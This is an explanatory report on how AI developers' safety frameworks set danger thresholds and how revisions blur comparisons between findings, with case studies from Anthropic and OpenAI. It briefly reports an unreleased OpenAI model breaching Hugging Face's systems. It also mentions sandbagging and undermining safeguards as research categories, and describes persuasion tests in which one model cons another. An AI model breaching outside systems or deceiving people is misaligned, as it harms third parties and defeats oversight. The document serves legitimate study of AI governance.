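# How revised capability thresholds and threat models make AI risk findings hard to compare over time

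## How developers decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for judging whether a model is dangerous and responding if it is. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first such policy from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025).

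These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks. Anthropic's covers dangers such as weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that speed up AI research so much that no one can assess the results in time, while a separate usage policy covers fraud, misinformation and similar abuse. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but Anthropic (2026) still called its own voluntary when it announced the third version.

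A developer commits to taking stronger precautions if a model has a certain ability. A capability threshold is the written description of that ability. A finding is the developer's published statement that a model has, has not, or may have crossed the threshold. To reach a finding, the developer runs a set of tests and uses a good deal of judgement, both of which are easier to see in a single case than in general terms.

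### One threshold, step by step

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, contains a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

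The threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who could cause harm, by what route and with what help from the model. Anthropic divides a threat model into actors, attack pathways, the bottlenecks that a model's abilities might remove, and the resulting harms. For CBRN-3, the actors are individuals or groups without specialist training, and the bottleneck is the expertise they lack. Anthropic worries about the number of such people, because a model that supplied the missing expertise could greatly increase how many actors can cause this kind of harm. It sees no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so it belongs to a different threat model with its own threshold, CBRN-4.

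An appendix to the policy turns the description into a comparison. It considers how far an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise at the start would get with full access to the model, and how far the same attacker would get with the online resources of 2023, which are the baseline. The difference is the model's uplift. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. It fixed the baseline in 2023 to measure how much risk the current generations of models have created since then.

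Even this fairly exact wording leaves room for argument. The policy's main table describes the ability to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix describes assisting them in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped with production but was useless for deployment would meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the table's. Anthropic also admits it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and it keeps a confidential list of the particular capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, so the public wording is only part of the threshold its staff apply.

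Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a full assessment. A model qualifies for a full assessment if it has a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation spent on training with gains from better algorithms. It also qualifies if there have been six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and in methods of getting good work out of it. The officer in charge of the policy can also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise, a model that meets neither condition needs no further testing, so for some models Anthropic relies on a finding it made about a predecessor.

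In the full assessment, Anthropic's staff must first make a compelling case that they have identified the most likely and most consequential threat models. They then run evaluations, which are practical tests of the skills relevant to those threat models. Anthropic designs these as early warnings that a model can trigger before it has the dangerous ability itself, so a high score does not yet mean the model has crossed the threshold. The testers must also try hard to draw out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. An attacker might steal the model or trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse, so the testers use versions without the safety training and allow for the tools, expert prompting and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could obtain. Last, they informally forecast how much the results might improve with further training and elicitation before the next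 round.

Staff collect all this in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they decide to release the model, they first share the decision and the report with Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on its policy.

Anthropic acts as though a model has crossed the threshold unless the report shows that the model is far enough below it. This burden of proof is unusual because no one has to show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic expected this to matter, and a footnote in the policy describes a possibly long period in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but Anthropic cannot rule the risk out.

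When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later in May 2025, it applied the stronger precautions because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3. It had not concluded that the model had done so. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that the question was still largely unresolved in February 2026, when Anthropic explained that the available biology tests could neither exclude nor prove a high risk. The stronger precautions therefore do not establish that the model can help a novice build a weapon.

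Anthropic numbers its precautions as AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These levels at first described both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 they have described only safeguards. "ASL-3" in a recent document therefore refers to the protections around a model, and only indirectly to what the model can do. Under ASL-2, the default in May 2025, the model learns to refuse harmful requests, and security is good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. A model that reaches CBRN-3 requires ASL-3. Security must then withstand criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not a state that singles the company out. Anthropic expected this security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. The deployment protections in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, include automatic classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, and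 rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards.

Under version 2.2, a company that needed ASL-3 but did not have it ready would have to use temporary measures of equal strength. If it could not, it would have to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Moving up a level also requires a second assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4. One round of testing can therefore produce two findings, "may have crossed" for CBRN-3 and "has not crossed" for CBRN-4.

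### How findings read in print

Most findings reach the public in a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model and that includes the model's safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) is a typical recent example. It has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, each with the evaluations behind the finding, followed by chapters on threat models and safeguards. OpenAI sorts these dangers into "tracked categories" and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, while Anthropic uses descriptions with labels like CBRN-3. OpenAI determined that both models in the GPT-6.2 release, Astra and Sol, meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

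In February 2026, Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, which are company-wide assessments due every three to six months and not tied to any release. They cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes how the policy had changed since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

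Developers report the same result with very different degrees of confidence, so the exact wording of a finding matters. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) stated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Recording the finding only as "not crossed" would considerably overstate Anthropic's confidence.

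OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. By 18 August it required its strictest security for work involving the model and had paused many training and testing jobs until they met the new standard. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. As with Claude Opus 4, the precautions began when the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, before any confirmation that it had.

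### Versions of the two frameworks

Both companies have revised their frameworks while issuing these findings. The table shows when each Anthropic version took effect and when OpenAI published or announced each of its versions.

| Framework | Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds introduced; ASLs now describe safeguards only |
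| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider threat within the scope of ASL-3 security |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside review |
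| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on the scope of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Sharper focus on specific risks; stronger requirements for reducing them |
| | Rewrite | Announced 18 August 2026 | No new text by early December 2026 |

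Anthropic published the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy nearly thirteen months after the first. In 2026, it revised the third version four times in less than five months. But a new version number does not always mean a new threshold. Version 2.2 changed a security standard and version 3.2 changed a review procedure, and neither changed the description of any dangerous capability. As of early December 2026, version 3.4 appears to be the newest.

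OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its published framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) committed the company to "evolve" the framework. It said this was urgent because of early evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, described new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The system card published a day earlier still reported its findings in the existing framework's terms, High and Critical.

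### Who compares findings across years

Developers now write directly for regulators, among other audiences. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. An official reading such a document wants to know whether the company kept its commitments and whether its newest model needs tighter control than the last one.

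Outside evaluators focus more narrowly on how much a given ability has changed. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability. SecureBio based this finding on benchmark comparisons between models, which is different from judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

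*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), illustrates the difference in its reading of the same release. GPT-6 Astra was already at Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest level, so the same finding for its successor did not show how much the ability had grown. Mowshowitz wondered whether OpenAI needed a higher level and relied instead on the test results, which suggested a moderate gain. In biology, the outside testers disagreed with one another. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while OpenAI's own results showed little change.

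Forecasters look for events they can put on a timeline, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A series of such findings would let them estimate the pace of progress, provided that the developer did not change the threshold in between.

The wider public mostly wants to know whether the models are safe enough and whether the companies keep their word. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that people had counted on commitments that Anthropic dropped in the 2026 rewrite. Most members of the public cannot independently check a finding. GovAI points out that even with the new Risk Reports, the system still relies largely on what developers report about themselves.

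## What must stay fixed for two findings to be comparable

A finding depends on the model and on the rules in force at the time, including the wording of the threshold, the tests and the standard of proof. If a developer publishes one finding in 2025 and another in 2026, the model has changed and the rules may have changed too. Readers cannot tell from the two results alone which change caused a difference between the findings.

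D(m, r) denotes the finding on model m under rule set r. It is 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it does not. A finding of "may have crossed" fits neither value well. Because the standard of proof is part of the rule set, the simplest convention is to count such a finding as 1 whenever the rules require the developer to treat unresolved doubt as a crossing. Under this convention, Claude Opus 4 gets a 1 for CBRN-3 under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

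### Separating the model from the rules

If an older model m₁ has rule set r₁ and a newer model m₂ has rule set r₂, assessing each model under each rule set gives four possible findings. Developers usually publish only two of them.

| | Older rule set (r₁) | Newer rule set (r₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model (m₁) | D(m₁, r₁), published | D(m₁, r₂), usually missing |
| Newer model (m₂) | D(m₂, r₁), usually missing | D(m₂, r₂), published |

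Adding and subtracting D(m₂, r₁) splits the difference between the published findings into two parts:

D(m₂, r₂) − D(m₁, r₁) = [D(m₂, r₁) − D(m₁, r₁)] + [D(m₂, r₂) − D(m₂, r₁)]

The first bracket compares two models under the old rules, so it measures the effect of changing the model. The second compares two rule sets on the new model, so it measures the effect of changing the rules.

Suppose a developer's older model scores 55 out of 100 on a test and its newer model scores 72. Between the two releases, the developer raises the capability threshold from 60 to 80.

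| | Line at 60 | Line at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, score 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer model, score 72 | 1 | 0 |

The new model crossed the line that the developer used to treat as dangerous, so the first bracket is 1. The revision makes the second bracket −1, which cancels this out. The developer therefore publishes "not crossed" both times, and a reader could easily think that nothing important has happened.

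Anyone who knew the scores could fill in the missing cell by comparing 72 with 60. But most real thresholds are written descriptions, so someone with access to the model would have to judge it against a text the developer has withdrawn. Even then, a 1 in that cell would not prove that the model is dangerous, because the old threshold may have been a poor guess.

### Why the order matters

The same calculation also works with the rules changing first:

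D(m₂, r₂) − D(m₁, r₁) = [D(m₁, r₂) − D(m₁, r₁)] + [D(m₂, r₂) − D(m₁, r₂)]

In the example, both brackets are now zero. Moving the threshold from 60 to 80 doesn't change the finding for a model that scores 55, and raising the score from 55 to 72 doesn't change it when the threshold is 80. The arithmetic is right in both orders, but they give different values because the revision affects only models that score between 60 and 80, so its effect depends on which model it is applied to.

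Demographers have long worked on this problem. In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two groups' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to the groups' make-up and a part due to their rates at each age (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). She also gave a version with a third part for the interaction of the two. In the example, the model's part under the old rules is 1, the rules' part for the old model is 0, and the interaction is −1. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares an interaction to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure to either one is arbitrary.

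The choice of order can also reverse a conclusion drawn from real data. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied deaths among intensive-care patients. Among patients with raised heart rates, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference group, it accounted for −0.7 points, which would mean it slightly favoured men, though this figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one component of the gap in 27 of 139 subsets of the data with linear regression, and in 76 with a pretrained neural network, though most of these reversals were not statistically significant.

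Quintero and colleagues object that averaging the two orders hides the disagreement when the signs differ, and they advise analysts always to report both directions. In the scoring example, the averages would be +½ for the model and −½ for the rules, which match neither calculation. For findings, following this advice means reporting all four cells.

Which of the two missing cells is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. D(m₂, r₁) matters most to someone who wants to know whether a new model can do what the developer once considered dangerous, while a forecaster who wants to restate old findings in today's terms needs D(m₁, r₂).

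Poverty statistics offer a real case with three of the four cells filled in. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day and revised its income data in the same update. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 went up from about 713 million to 838 million. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives enough figures to separate the two changes for 2024:

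| | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Old income data | about 692 million | not given |
| New income data | about 540 million (old line adjusted for inflation) | 817 million |

The new data lowered the count by about 152 million and the higher line raised it by about 277 million, a net increase of 125 million, from 692 million to 817 million. Someone who saw only those two totals might conclude that the poor were worse off than statisticians had thought, when the new data showed them to be somewhat better off.

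### What a reader can infer from the published findings

Some revisions let a reader infer whether a model would have crossed a threshold it was not assessed against. A new threshold is harder than the old one if every model that crosses it would also have crossed the old one, and easier if every model that crossed the old one would also cross the new one.

| New line | If the newer model crosses it | If the newer model does not cross it |
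|---|---|---|
| Harder | The model also crosses the old line | Nothing follows about the old line |
| Easier | Nothing follows about the old line | The model does not cross the old line either |
| Neither | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

The scoring example falls in the top right cell. A finding of "not crossed" at a threshold of 80 is true of a model that scores 55, 72 or 79, but 72 and 79 are both above the old threshold.

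The clearest evidence of progress is an older model that did not cross the old threshold and a newer model that crossed a harder one. The newer model must then also cross the old threshold, and the older model would fail the harder one. Whichever threshold is used, the whole change in the finding comes from the model. Two findings of "not crossed" are much less informative if the new threshold is harder, because the newer model might have crossed the old one. If the new threshold is easier, the same two findings are good evidence that the newer model is still below the old one.

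A reader can infer a little more by assuming that the newer model is at least as capable as the older one in every relevant way. If the older model crossed the old threshold and the newer model did not cross the revised one, the newer model must still cross the old threshold, so the revision explains the entire change. SecureBio's mixed biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that this assumption needs checking, though it often looks safe.

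The effect of revising a written threshold depends partly on whether "and" or "or" joins its conditions. If a model crosses by being able to do X or Y, deleting Y makes the threshold harder to cross because it removes one way of crossing. If the model must be able to do both, deleting Y makes the threshold easier to cross. Replacing Y with Z usually makes it neither harder nor easier, since some models can do Y but not Z and others can do Z but not Y. The comparison also has to cover the whole rule set. A developer could write a harder threshold but also start treating unresolved doubts as crossings, in which case the new rules as a whole might make crossing neither harder nor easier.

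### The parts of a rule set that can move

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of several AI developers. Elements such as the attacker's skill, the target and how much of the attack the model automates recur across the thresholds, but companies define them differently. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, while one of Magic's is met only if the model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. The table lists the parts of a rule set that a developer can change and the usual effect of changing each one alone.

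| Part | What it settles | Usual effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Which kinds of danger the framework covers | Removing a category leaves no line to cross, so D has no value |
| Level | How severe an ability within the category has to be | Removing the lower of two levels leaves only the harder line |
| Actor | Whom the model would help | Usually neither harder nor easier |
| Harm | How much damage counts | A higher minimum makes the line harder |
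| Baseline | What the model's help is compared with | A stronger baseline makes the line harder |
| Tests | What the developer runs, and how hard it tries to draw out the model's abilities | More thorough testing makes the line easier to cross |
| Standard of proof | What someone must show, and what happens in case of doubt | Requiring proof of danger instead of proof of safety makes the line harder |
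| Unit assessed | A model alone, a model with tools, or several systems together | Adding tools makes the line easier to cross |

When a developer drops a category, later system cards contain no findings on it. A comparison over time should leave those entries blank so that readers don't mistake the missing findings for zeros.

Changing the actor from novices to experts is hard to classify as making a threshold stricter or looser, because a model can meet either version without meeting the other. One model might explain the basics well enough to help a novice but add nothing for an expert, who needs help only with the most difficult steps. Another might give experts useful technical answers that a novice could not follow.

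The baseline can move even if the threshold's wording stays the same. Suppose each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, and a model crosses the threshold if it scores at least 15 points above the baseline. If the baseline stays at the first model's score, the third model crosses the threshold with a gain of 20. If the baseline is always the previous model's score, every gain is 10 and no model crosses, however capable the models become. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this kind of "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows undetected because developers measure it against a shifting baseline. Jackson and colleagues find that most frameworks compare new models with existing AI systems, and that many do not define the baseline clearly.

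They also criticise words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which most frameworks leave undefined. Two teams could apply the same sentence differently, and so could one team a year later. Keeping the text fixed therefore does not guarantee that the rules stay the same in practice.

The scoring method must also stay fixed. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that an average score and an estimate of which skills a model has mastered measure different things, so switching from one to the other breaks the comparison even if the questions stay the same.

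Some changes to frameworks don't affect D. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks changes to developers' commitments along six dimensions, one of which is the consequence that follows from a result. Weakening that consequence can matter a great deal for safety, but the finding stays comparable.

### Better measures and continuous ones

Developers can have good reasons to change a threshold. The old one may describe the wrong ability or use a test that every new model passes. Keeping it would preserve the comparison with earlier models but make the finding less useful for deciding what to do about the current model.

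*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing safety measurements. It must make sense to compare the quantities, and each measurement must capture its quantity accurately. The paper is about attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, but the conditions apply more widely. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one would fail the first condition, even if both survival rates were accurate. A revised threshold can cause the same problem, because the new finding may measure something different from the old one even if it is more accurate.

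Readers therefore need to know what the developer revised. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) separates disputes about a concept from disputes about the instrument that measures it. If a developer keeps its threshold but replaces a weak test with a stronger one, the two findings at least concern the same ability, and a reader can ask how far the old test fell short. If the developer redefines the ability, better testing cannot make the findings comparable.

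Statistical offices strongly prefer continuity in how they run surveys. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) explains that every survey has systematic errors, which remain invisible as long as the process stays the same. If a survey undercounts crime by the same amount every year, the error cancels out when analysts subtract one year's count from another's. A redesign changes the error, and analysts can mistake that for a change in crime.

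In 2005, after budget cuts, the Dutch national statistics office replaced its crime survey, rewrote the questionnaire and moved many of the interviews from face-to-face to telephone. It could not afford to run the old and new surveys side by side. The estimated number of offences jumped while the government was trying to reduce crime, and the statisticians had to use a model to separate the real change from the effect of the redesign.

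Even small changes can make findings hard to compare. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, appeared to show a steep fall in reading ability between 1984 and 1986. Zwick (1992) reports that this resulted partly from seemingly minor changes to the test, including a change in the order of its material. The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) describes the researcher Albert Beaton's maxim, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," as NAEP's guiding rule.

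Keeping a measure the same helps less with a yes-or-no finding than with a count. A survey that consistently undercounts crime still shows whether crime is rising. But if a danger threshold is too high, evaluations will keep finding that it has not been crossed while the models improve, and the first warning will come late. The case for correcting a bad threshold is therefore stronger than the case for correcting a slightly inaccurate survey.

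Ho (2022), in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*, describes the dilemma in education. Measuring progress requires a constant test, but what students learn keeps changing, so a constant test gradually stops measuring what schools teach. In 2005, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress decided that its new final-year mathematics content differed too much from the old to continue the existing trend line. It raised the share of algebra questions from 25% to 35%, set new achievement standards and began a new trend line. The changes for younger pupils were small, so their trend line continued. A revision can break one trend line and leave another intact, so when an AI framework with several thresholds is revised, comparability needs to be judged separately for each threshold.

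*The evidence paradox* (Dixon, Travers and Hood, 2015) describes a similar argument among British officials and academics about government spending figures. The definition of central government's administration costs had changed so much during the 2000s that no meaningful comparison was possible. Those in favour of change replied that accounting methods improve, policies change, and organisations learn to game an indicator that stays the same. Gaming is a concern with AI developers too, because a company that knows exactly which test decides the finding has a reason to do well on that test in particular.

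A developer that chooses a new threshold must also meet it with its own models, and a looser threshold can save it money and time. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. They recommend that developers state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity of harm. If that maximum stayed fixed, a developer could improve its thresholds and tests, and readers could still see whether it had begun to accept more risk.

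The most direct solution is to apply both the old and new rules for a time, which supplies the missing figures. Some officials in the British discussion considered this too much work and said that policymakers had no interest in what the figures might have been. Dixon and colleagues replied that, in that case, the government should not present the numbers as a series.

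## Categories and levels removed from OpenAI's framework in 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3 and o4-mini under it the next day. It had rated its earlier models under the beta version of December 2023. The system card for o3 and o4-mini gives findings only under version 2, so anyone comparing these models with earlier ones has to start from the two versions of the framework and the test scores that OpenAI published with its ratings.

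### Differences between the two versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. OpenAI planned to rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category, once before and once after mitigations, the measures that keep an ability from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed the categories, the levels and the practice of rating models before and after mitigations.

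| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical, AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Reporting | A score before mitigations and a score after them | A report on capabilities and, for models at High or above, a report on safeguards |
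| Risks without thresholds | A standing search for "unknown unknowns" | Five research categories |
| Condition for release | A score of Medium or lower after mitigations | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The five research categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. None has a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for these categories and to share summaries of its work "where feasible". For the tracked categories, it promised evaluation results with every major release.

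Version 2 lists possible responses instead of thresholds. For autonomous replication, the response is to make it a tracked category. Under the beta, a model was already Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with minimal human instruction.

Two of the old ratings therefore have no single successor. OpenAI kept biology and chemistry as a tracked category, with new wording, and made nuclear and radiological threats a research category. It split model autonomy into one tracked category, AI self-improvement, and two research categories, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. A "Medium" rating for model autonomy in February 2025 and a "not High" finding for AI self-improvement in April therefore describe different abilities.

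### What the Low and Medium ratings recorded

The table shows five of the last models that OpenAI rated under the beta. The ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* and *o1 System Card* (2024), its *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep Research System Card* (2025), and its system card for GPT-4.5 (2025). Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question across many web pages. The last row gives OpenAI's (2025) findings for o3 and o4-mini under version 2.

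| Model | Persuasion | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o1 (December 2024) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | No finding | Below High (biological and chemical only) | Below High | Below High (AI self-improvement only) |

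Of the twenty ratings under the beta framework, twelve were Medium and eight were Low. A reader could see that o1 was rated higher than GPT-4o for CBRN, and that deep research was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for cybersecurity. On the new scale, all twenty would be rated "below High".

The beta had four levels separated by three thresholds. OpenAI removed the threshold between Low and Medium, which was the only one that any of these five models had crossed. Readers can still convert a Medium rating to "below High", but they can't tell from "below High" alone whether a model was Low or Medium.

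Readers can sometimes recover the lost rating from test scores. OpenAI measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. It sorts the challenges into high-school, college and professional difficulty and reports the share a model solves within a set number of attempts (ten for GPT-4o and twelve for the other models).

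| Model | High school | College | Professional | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Low |
| Deep research, without web access | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
| o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |
| o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |

OpenAI linked certain scores on these challenges to its risk levels. The system cards don't give the cut-offs, but deep research's results narrow them down. OpenAI judged the model's scores without web access high enough for Medium. Its scores with web access were much higher, largely because it found published solutions online, but still not high enough for High. At every difficulty, o3's score lies between deep research's two results, so o3 would probably have been Medium under the beta. o4-mini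 matched deep research's score without web access on the college challenges and did slightly worse on the other two sets, so it could have been Medium or lower.

This is an estimate because the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, reviewed the scores and used its judgment to choose the rating. Still, the estimate for o3 is fairly reliable because OpenAI tested o3 and deep research in the same way, on a set of over 100 challenges, less than two months apart.

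The four-cell table for o1 and o3 can then be filled in for cybersecurity:

| Cybersecurity | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Low (published) | Below High (inferred) |
| o3 | Medium (inferred) | Below High (published) |

The inference about o1 under version 2 has good support. With o3, OpenAI introduced a new test in which a model has to attack a simulated company network from start to finish. It also ran several older models on the test "for historical analysis". Neither o1 nor o3 could get through the network without partial solution code, and o1 did much worse than o3 on the capture-the-flag challenges.

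The two published findings, "Low" in December and "below High" in April, are compatible with no progress. The beta column shows enough progress to cross a threshold OpenAI had used two months earlier.

OpenAI wrote that o1 could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat, and that this met the Medium threshold. Its later summary for o3 and o4-mini repeats the description almost word for word but leaves out the level.

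### How OpenAI measured persuasion before it dropped the category

The beta defined its persuasion levels by the quality of human persuasion that a model could match at almost no cost. At Low, the model's output was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. At Medium, it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. At High, it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. At Critical, the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

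OpenAI's first worked example of the framework was a model rated High for persuasion. OpenAI would hold the model back until mitigations had reduced the risk to Medium, and would protect it from thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups.

OpenAI rated all five models in the ratings table Medium for persuasion, but it reached this rating in different ways. For GPT-4o, it measured how far the model's articles and chatbots shifted people's political opinions, and judged the results against thresholds it had registered in advance. The AI material was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it did better in three cases out of twelve, which put the text version of the model just over the Medium threshold. The voice version remained at Low. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings,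 and its conversations 65% of the effect of human ones.

OpenAI judged that o1's written arguments were about as persuasive as human ones on the same topics, but no better than those of top human writers. It tested deep research on posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human evaluators scored the model's replies and real replies for persuasiveness, and a randomly chosen reply from the model scored higher than a randomly chosen human one roughly 80 to 90% of the time.

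Two days later, OpenAI based its rating of GPT-4.5 on two simulated games with no human participants. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o. It received a payment in 57% of conversations, compared with 36% for deep research, and often succeeded by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research got more money in total, so which model did better depended on the measure. In the other game, GPT-4.5 had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research.

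"Medium" therefore covered experiments on people's opinions, scores for written arguments, and games between two AI systems. OpenAI wrote in both of its February 2025 system cards that it was reconsidering its approach to testing persuasion, because real-world persuasion also depends on how someone personalises the content, distributes it and presents it over time.

The four-cell table for persuasion is much emptier than the one for cybersecurity:

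| Persuasion | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Medium (published) | No threshold, so no finding is possible |
| o3 | Empty | No threshold, so no finding is possible |

o3 has no persuasion rating under the beta framework, though someone with access to the model could still test it and assign one. The best available substitute is the rating for deep research, which ran on an early version of o3. That substitute is weak because OpenAI had optimised the early version for web browsing and it did worse than GPT-4o at the secret-word game, so o3 itself may well have been more persuasive. Medium is a reasonable guess for o3's rating, but it remains uncertain.

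In version 2, OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that the company would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying and would investigate influence operations. However, OpenAI promises evaluation results with each major release only for the three tracked categories, and its threshold findings for o3 and o4-mini cover only those categories.

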